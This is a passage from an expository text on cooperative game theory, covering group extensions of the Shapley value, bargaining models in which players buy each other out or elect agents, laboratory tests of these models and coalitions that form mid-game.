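| Sum of the separate Shapley values | q/t | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Merge | 1/(t − q + 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Union | 1/t | 1/3 | 5/6 |

Under Merge, the group counts as one claimant among t − q + 1. Under Union, it gets one member's share, no matter how many of its members took part.

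Another way to compute the Union value is to remove the members one at a time and add up the Shapley value each has just before being removed. In the any-two game, player 1 has 1/3. After player 1 is removed, player 2 has 1/2 in the game with player 3, so the Union value of players 1 and 2 is 5/6. The order of removal doesn't matter, so the Union value measures the damage if the whole group leaves.

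Suppose players A and B produce one unit together, and C and D produce another. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} both have a Merge value of 1. The Union value is 1/2 for {A, B} and 1 for {A, C}, because losing A and B stops half of production, whereas losing A and C stops all of it.

Kucharczuk and Skibski (2026), in *Group Vitality Indices*, reach a similar conclusion for networks. They study measures that rate a node by how much its removal harms the network, and prove that each measure has only one extension to groups that keeps this meaning. That extension corresponds to the Union value. Merging nodes can mislead because it turns two unimportant nodes at opposite edges of a network into one central node, creating a connection that doesn't exist in the network.

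The Union value cannot be used as the payoff to a group that bargains as one player. In the all-or-nothing game, the group of players 1 and 2 has a Union value of 1/3 and player 3 also has 1/3, so a third of the total is left unallocated.

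## Games in which merging is itself a move

In the models so far, either the theorist merges the players or the players choose their coalitions before play begins. Merging can also be a move in the game. One player buys another's position, or wins the right to act for him, and then plays for both as a single player. A player can refuse to merge, and he may have good reason to refuse, since merging sometimes lowers the members' total share.

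### Buying the other player out

Gul (1989), in *Bargaining Foundations of Shapley Value*, gives each player a resource that he can combine with the resources of others. The worth v(S) is what the resources of the players in S can earn together. McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, set out the rules for each period as follows:

1. Chance picks two of the remaining players, and then picks one of the two to make an offer.
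2. The proposer names a price. If the other player accepts, he takes the money and leaves the game, and the proposer now owns the resources of both. If he refuses, both stay.
3. Every remaining player earns one period's income from what he owns. The income is scaled so that owning the resources of S forever is worth v(S).

A payment one period later is worth δ times as much, where δ is slightly below 1. The shorter the periods, the closer δ is to 1. The buyer doesn't have to divide anything afterwards, because the price has already settled the seller's share.

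Gul's theorem concerns stationary subgame perfect equilibria. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out. It is stationary if players act the same way whenever they face the same coalitions. As the periods get shorter, the players' expected payoffs in an efficient equilibrium of this kind approach their Shapley values.

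A seller has a single item worth 1 to either of two buyers. If the players arrive in random order, the seller adds 1 unless he arrives first, so his Shapley value is 2/3 and each buyer's is 1/6. Suppose the players are very patient and expect these amounts. If the seller and one buyer have merged, together they have 1 and the other buyer gets nothing. If the two buyers have merged, they and the seller need each other and are equally likely to make the offer, so each side gets 1/2 on average.

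In the first meeting, a player accepts any price that is at least what he expects if he refuses. When the seller meets a buyer, the seller pays 1/6 and keeps 5/6 if he makes the offer, and the buyer pays 2/3 and keeps 1/3 if he makes it. The seller therefore averages 3/4 and the buyer 1/4. When the two buyers meet, the one who makes the offer pays 1/6 for a merged position worth 1/2, so each averages 1/4.

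| First meeting (probability 1/3 each) | Seller | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and buyer 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Seller and buyer 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Buyer 1 and buyer 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The averages equal the amounts the players expected, so these expectations are consistent, and no others are. If the seller expects x and the buyers expect to share the rest equally, the first meeting gives him x/2 + 1/3 on average, which equals x only when x is 2/3. Each merged pair of seller and buyer divides its payoff into 3/4 for the seller and 1/4 for the buyer, which is also the Owen value for that pair.

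### When players refuse to merge

The calculation assumes that every meeting ends in agreement. This can happen in equilibrium only if merging never lowers the pair's total Shapley share in any coalition structure that could arise. Gul calls this condition value-additivity. McQuillin and Sugden confirm that an equilibrium with agreement at every meeting exists if the game is also strictly superadditive, meaning that any two coalitions earn strictly more together than apart.

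The seller's game is value-additive, but the all-or-nothing game, in which three players earn 1 only if they all cooperate, is not. Two players who merge in the all-or-nothing game can expect 1/2 in total, compared with 2/3 if they stay apart and somehow still reach the Shapley value. Each player would therefore prefer that the other two merge first.

In one equilibrium of this game, players 1 and 2 merge whenever they meet, and player 3 refuses to merge with anyone until they have. When the players are patient, players 1 and 2 get 1/4 each and player 3 gets 1/2. Player 1 would not merge with player 3 first, because together they would get 1/2 instead of 3/4. Players 1 and 2 gain nothing by holding out against each other, since player 3 will not merge with either of them first. The outcome depends on who has to merge first, which the Shapley value does not take into account.

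The outcome is worse in the three-firm market, where no two firms ever merge and so the three never earn the cartel's 36. A coalition's worth in this market depends on the coalition structure, so the market lies outside Gul's model, but the same rules can be applied to it. Suppose two firms merge. Together they earn at a rate of 16 in that period, and in the next period they make a deal with the third firm that gives each side 18 on average. The merger is therefore worth slightly less than 18 to the pair. But each firm can be sure of at least 9 by refusing every offer, because a merger between its rivals only raises its profit. Two firms therefore need at least 18 between them to agree to merge, which is more than the merger is worth.

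### The dispute over efficiency

Gul's theorem concerned efficient equilibria, and its proof assumed that every meeting in such an equilibrium ends in agreement. This seemed obvious because, if merging always raises the total, a refusal appears to waste time.

*Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement* (Hart and Levy, 1997) gives an eight-player counterexample to the claim that efficiency implies immediate agreement. Six players own one unit of raw material each, and the other two each own a factory that can turn any amount of material into the same amount of money. One factory can process all the material, so a coalition gains nothing from owning both. But while the factories have separate owners, a player with material can put it to use by merging with either of them. If the two factory owners meet in the first period, which has probability 1/28, the players as a group do better if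 the two refuse to merge and wait for other meetings.

Refusing raises the expected total only slightly, from about 3.712 to 3.713 when δ = 0.9. But the gain is positive for every δ between 0 and 1, and it stays positive after a small change in the worths that makes the game strictly superadditive, at least for values of δ above any chosen threshold.

The factory owners have the opposite interest. Each has a Shapley value of 1 out of a total of 6, because he adds value only if he arrives before his rival. A single owner of both factories would have a value of 3. The merger delays production slightly but ends the competition for material, so two patient owners who met would want to merge.

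Hart and Levy concluded that Gul's results need restating, with "such that all meetings end in agreement" in place of "efficient". They claimed that agreement at every meeting isn't the most efficient way to play their game, but not that the game has an efficient equilibrium with refusals. Later work uses the restated theorem.

According to McQuillin and Sugden, Gul showed in his reply, *Efficiency and Immediate Agreement* (1999), that in convex games, agreement at every meeting gives the highest expected total among stationary ways of playing. The step in the proof therefore holds for convex games. But players may still refuse to agree, as they do in the all-or-nothing game, which is convex.

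### Bargaining with a deadline

Gul's game can go on forever, and even when one equilibrium leads to the Shapley value, others may not. McQuillin and Sugden fixed the number of bargaining periods and had players earn v(S) only at the end, where S is what a player owns by then. One can then solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last period.

With one period left, the seller and a buyer who meet split 1 equally, and two buyers who meet have nothing to gain. The seller meets a buyer with probability 2/3, so his expected payoff is 1/3. With two periods left, the players know what they would get by waiting, and the same reasoning gives the seller 5/9. Each further period halves the gap between his expected payoff and 2/3.

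| Periods left | Seller expects | Each buyer expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.167 |

McQuillin and Sugden prove that with enough periods, every equilibrium gives payoffs arbitrarily close to the Shapley value, provided that a merger between two coalitions never raises the Shapley share of any third. Value-additivity is a weaker condition, since it requires only that the outsiders as a group do not gain. The two conditions are equivalent for three players but not for larger games, and with five or more players, value-additivity may not be enough for the result to hold in the version with a deadline. The stronger condition also rules out the unwanted stationary equilibria in Gul's original game.

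The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The all-or-nothing game violates it, because an outsider's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the other two players merge. With a deadline, the players refuse every offer until two periods remain. If nobody merged then, nobody would earn anything, so whichever two players meet merge. They get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. Each player is equally likely to be the one left out, so his expected payoff is still 1/3, his Shapley value.

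McQuillin and Sugden extend their result to games in which a coalition's worth depends on how the outsiders have grouped themselves. The payoffs then approach the Shapley value of the delta worths, which are calculated by assuming that all the outsiders merge. Their bargaining model therefore gives the delta rule some support, but only if the delta worths meet the same condition. The three-firm market doesn't meet it. The delta worths there are 16 for one firm, 16 for two and 36 for all three, so a firm's share rises from 12 to 18 when the other two merge.

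### Who keeps the right to make offers

In Gul's game, a player who buys another's resources does not also acquire that player's chance of making an offer, so the merged player is as likely to make the next offer as anyone else. Gul found that a version with partnerships no longer leads to the Shapley value. Lee (2013), in *Bargaining and Buyout*, attributes the difference to the fact that a partnership adds together its members' chances of making an offer. Vidal-Puga's coalitions keep this same right to talk.

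The change helps the side that merges. In the all-or-nothing game, a merged pair with two of the three chances gets 2/3 instead of 1/2, so two players who meet no longer lose by merging. In the seller's game, two merged buyers get 2/3 and leave the seller 1/3. If the first meeting is still random, the seller's expected payoff falls from 2/3 to 5/9, and each buyer's rises from 1/6 to 2/9.

Lee also lets players choose their partners. A proposer can make an offer to any group at once, and if every member accepts, he buys them out and takes over their chances to propose. This would solve the problem of the three-firm market, because a firm that can buy both of the others at once pays each slightly less than 12, and immediate full merger is an equilibrium.

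But the freedom to choose also lets players deliberately stop at a partial merger. Suppose player 1 can earn 0.3 with either of the other two players, all three can earn 1 together, and every other coalition earns nothing. If δ is 0.9 and everyone expects a full merger in the first period, each of the other two accepts a price of 0.3.

- If player 1 buys both, he pays 0.6 and keeps 0.40.
- If he buys only player 2, he pays 0.3. He now owns resources worth 0.3 by themselves and has two of the three chances to propose, so his position is worth 0.72. He keeps 0.42.

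Player 1 prefers the second plan, so immediate full merger is not an equilibrium. With these worths, this is true whenever δ is above 0.875. Lee proves more generally that no stationary equilibrium is efficient if the players are patient enough, some coalition short of all the players can earn something, and at least one player adds something to the grand coalition. The all-or-nothing game and others like it are exceptions because a smaller coalition there gives its owner nothing to fall back on.

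The players merge fully after finitely many periods, so the loss from delay disappears as δ approaches 1, but the intermediate mergers still occur. In the seller's game, the two buyers earn nothing without the seller, but each sometimes buys out the other because the merged buyer is then as indispensable as the seller. When the players are very patient, the seller again gets 5/9. Lee finds that in three-player games of this type, where a coalition earns either 1 or nothing, the payoffs are more equal than under the Shapley value.

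Workers who face a single firm behave like the buyers. Lee shows that if they are patient enough, one sometimes buys out the other so that the firm must deal with a single union, even though the union produces nothing by itself. If an extra worker adds little to output, wages can exceed what each worker adds. In a similar model without buyouts, the workers bargain separately and wages fall to what each worker adds.

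### Electing an agent

In Nash's *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008), a player votes to accept another player as his agent rather than selling his position. The agent can then use everything the coalition has and divide its earnings as he likes. But the game is repeated, so players who have seen an agent keep too much can stop voting for him.

With three players, two rounds of election lead to the grand coalition:

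1. In the first round, each player may vote to accept one of the other two, or nobody. If there are several votes, chance picks one to count. The player who cast it now has an agent, who leads a coalition of two.
2. In the second round, the leader and the remaining player face each other. Either may accept the other. The winner becomes the final agent, receives the worth of the grand coalition, which is 1, and decides what each player gets.

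If nobody votes for anyone, the talks end with a small probability, and otherwise the players hold the election again. If the talks end in the second round, the members of the two-player coalition split its worth equally and the third player gets nothing.

A player does not choose directly how often to accept. He chooses a demand d, and a formula turns it into an acceptance probability. If the other player, as agent, would give him u, he accepts with probability

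a = A/(1 + A), where A = exp((u − d)/ε).

The number ε sets how sharply a player's chance of accepting changes with the offer. He accepts an offer equal to his demand half the time. If ε = 0.01 and his demand is 0.36, he accepts about 12% of the time when offered 0.34 and about 27% of the time when offered 0.35. Raising the payment from 0.34 to 0.35 thus more than doubles the agent's chance of being elected, which gives the agent a reason to share. In the first round, a player doesn't yet know his final payment, so he compares his demand with the payoff he can expect after accepting each of the others.

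Each player's demands and payments have to be best replies to those of the others. In general this gives 42 equations in 42 unknowns (18 acceptance probabilities and 24 payments), which Nash and three student assistants solved numerically. If two of the three players are in the same position, 21 equations are enough, and if all three are, seven are enough.

Nash published two worked games in which players 1 and 2 are the only pair that can earn anything. He compares the payoffs with the Shapley value and the nucleolus, another way of dividing v(N). A coalition's excess is its worth minus what its members receive, so a larger excess means a stronger complaint. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. When v(1,2) is 2/3, for example, payments of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 give both the pair {1,2} and player 3 alone an excess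 of −1/6. Changing player 3's share would raise one of these excesses, and dividing the rest unequally between players 1 and 2 would raise the next-largest excess.

| | Players 1 and 2, each | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **v(1,2) = 1/3** | | |
| Agencies method | 0.341 | 0.318 |
| Nucleolus | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shapley value | 0.389 | 0.222 |
| **v(1,2) = 2/3** | | |
| Agencies method | 0.364 | 0.272 |
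| Nucleolus | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| Shapley value | 0.444 | 0.111 |

In the first game, the agencies method comes close to the nucleolus. In the second, it gives a more equal division than either of the others. Doubling what players 1 and 2 can earn by themselves raises their payoffs by only about 0.02 each. The final agent is selfish and has full control over the money, but the division hardly depends on who he is or how he was elected. In the first game, he gives players 1 and 2 about 0.341 each and player 3 about 0.318.

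When failed elections are likely to be repeated, the players rarely vote for each other and wait for better terms. Nash compares them to patient negotiators. They lose little by waiting, since the talks seldom end before somebody accepts. In a game where each pair is worth 1/5, the players get at least 90% of the possible total once ε is 1/20 or less.

The method has weaknesses, some of which Nash pointed out. The modeller chooses the acceptance formula rather than deriving it from the players' interests, and Nash wrote that designing such a model is partly a matter of artistic discretion. When two players had different values of ε, the bargain shifted in favour of one of them even though the underlying problem was the same, so Nash required the same ε for everybody. The equal split of a pair's worth also limits a player whom both others need, because he can't demand more than half from a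 partner if the talks fail.

The calculations also stop working when pairs are strong. As v(1,2) rose past about 0.7, the equations gave player 3 a negative probability of accepting the leader of the other two. Nash suspected that some games, which he called pro-cooperative, suit a single prediction, while in others any two players can learn to act as allies and keep most of the gains. In those other games, each of the three possible alliances would be a stable outcome, and an average over them would not match any of them.

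### Merging in the laboratory

Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten tested the method with human players in Cologne and published the experiment in 2012 as *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*. Selten chose ten three-player games and designed the procedure. The voting and payoff rules were the same as in the model, but the participants didn't have to state demands and could think about the game however they wished.

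The computed payoffs were difficult to test directly because the pairs in most of the ten games were too strong for the equations to be solved. Nash reported that the outcomes were more egalitarian than the Shapley value or the nucleolus would suggest, and the worked games show the same tendency. This supports the broad pattern but not the particular formula for acceptance, because many other models, or a simple taste for fairness, would also predict payoffs near equality.

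Later experiments with other procedures suggest that the bargaining rules affect whether everyone joins one coalition. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) compares two strict procedures without buyouts that should both lead to the Shapley value on average. In Eyal Winter's procedure, players take turns announcing what they demand for joining a coalition. In Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's, a randomly chosen player makes an offer to all the others, and if anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with what he can earn alone.

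People often fail to reach full cooperation under these rules. Chessa and colleagues think that one reason is that the Shapley value appears only as an average over the possible orders of play, while the payoffs in any single order can be very unequal. The seller's game is an extreme case:

| Procedure | Seller moves first | A buyer moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | Seller gets 1 | The second player gets 1 |
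| Offers | Seller gets 1 | That buyer gets 0, seller and other buyer get 1/2 each |

Under the first procedure, even the seller gets nothing if he moves last. A participant who draws a bad position can see this and may refuse out of annoyance.

Chessa and colleagues then let participants make and revise offers or demands freely. All the players joined forces significantly more often than under the strict procedures, and they earned more. Whether they negotiated through offers or demands made little difference. When they could also chat, they divided the money equally more often. Repeated adjustment seems to explain most of the increase in cooperation and earnings, and the agencies method also allows it, from one round of the repeated game to the next.

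### Coalitions that form in the middle of a game

*The strategy of conflict and cooperation* (Ismail, 2018) lets players merge while they are playing an ordinary game with a sequence of moves, whereas in the buyout and agency models they bargain over coalition worths that are already fixed. Each possible coalition has its own payoff function, which may depend on which other coalitions exist. When players i and j form a coalition, each becomes an agent of a new player, {i, j}, and is expected to choose moves in its interest. They can also leave the coalition, possibly at a cost.

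Ismail's example has four firms. Firm 1 chooses whether to enter a small market, where firm 2 leads and firm 3 follows, or a large one, where firm 4 is the only seller. The firms already there can fight or accommodate the newcomer. A coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs.

| What happens | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small market, both accommodate | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
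| Small market, firm 2 fights, firm 3 accommodates | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Small market, both fight | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Large market, firm 4 fights | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Large market, firm 4 accommodates | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The solution builds up from play without coalitions:

1. If everyone acts alone, firm 4 would fight, so firm 1 enters the small market, where both firms accommodate. Firm 1 gets 30.
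2. Firms 2 and 3 would do better by merging and both fighting, which gives them 100 in total instead of 70. Firm 1 foresees this and enters the large market, where it gets 20 and firms 2 and 3 get nothing.
3. Firm 2 would rather merge with firm 1. Firm 1 enters the small market and firm 2 accommodates, so they get 30 and 40 instead of 20 and 0.
4. Firm 4 foresees that and would be left with nothing. It offers firm 1 a coalition in which firm 1 enters the large market and firm 4 accommodates. Each gets 60.

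Firms 1 and 4 form a coalition, but its terms depend on a coalition that does not form, between firms 1 and 2. If firm 1 got 40 and firm 4 got 80 when firm 4 fights, firm 1 would no longer want to join firm 2 for 30. Firm 4 would then fight, since it would not risk driving firm 1 to join firm 2, and firms 1 and 4 would not form a coalition.

Firms 1 and 4 earn 120 in total whether firm 4 fights or accommodates, so a merged player who looked only at the total would be indifferent. But firm 1 would refuse the plan in which firm 4 fights, because it would get 20 instead of the 30 it could get with firm 2. Since the members here keep their own payoffs, a coalition has to be worth joining for each of them.

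Ismail calls the solution a cooperative equilibrium system. It specifies what the players do and which coalitions exist at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. At each point, no single player gains by changing his move, no coalition gains by changing its joint plan, and no member prefers another coalition or being alone. Ismail proves that every finite game of this kind has such a system. If the players always know all earlier moves, there is a system in which nobody randomises, and a recursive procedure like the four steps finds it.

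Strong equilibria and coalition-proof equilibria, by contrast, may not exist. Coalition-proof equilibrium also does not account for deviations in which a member of the deviating group makes a new pact with an outsider. The market-entry example depends on such a pact, since firm 2 leaves firm 3 to join firm 1, and firm 1 then leaves firm 2 to join firm 4.
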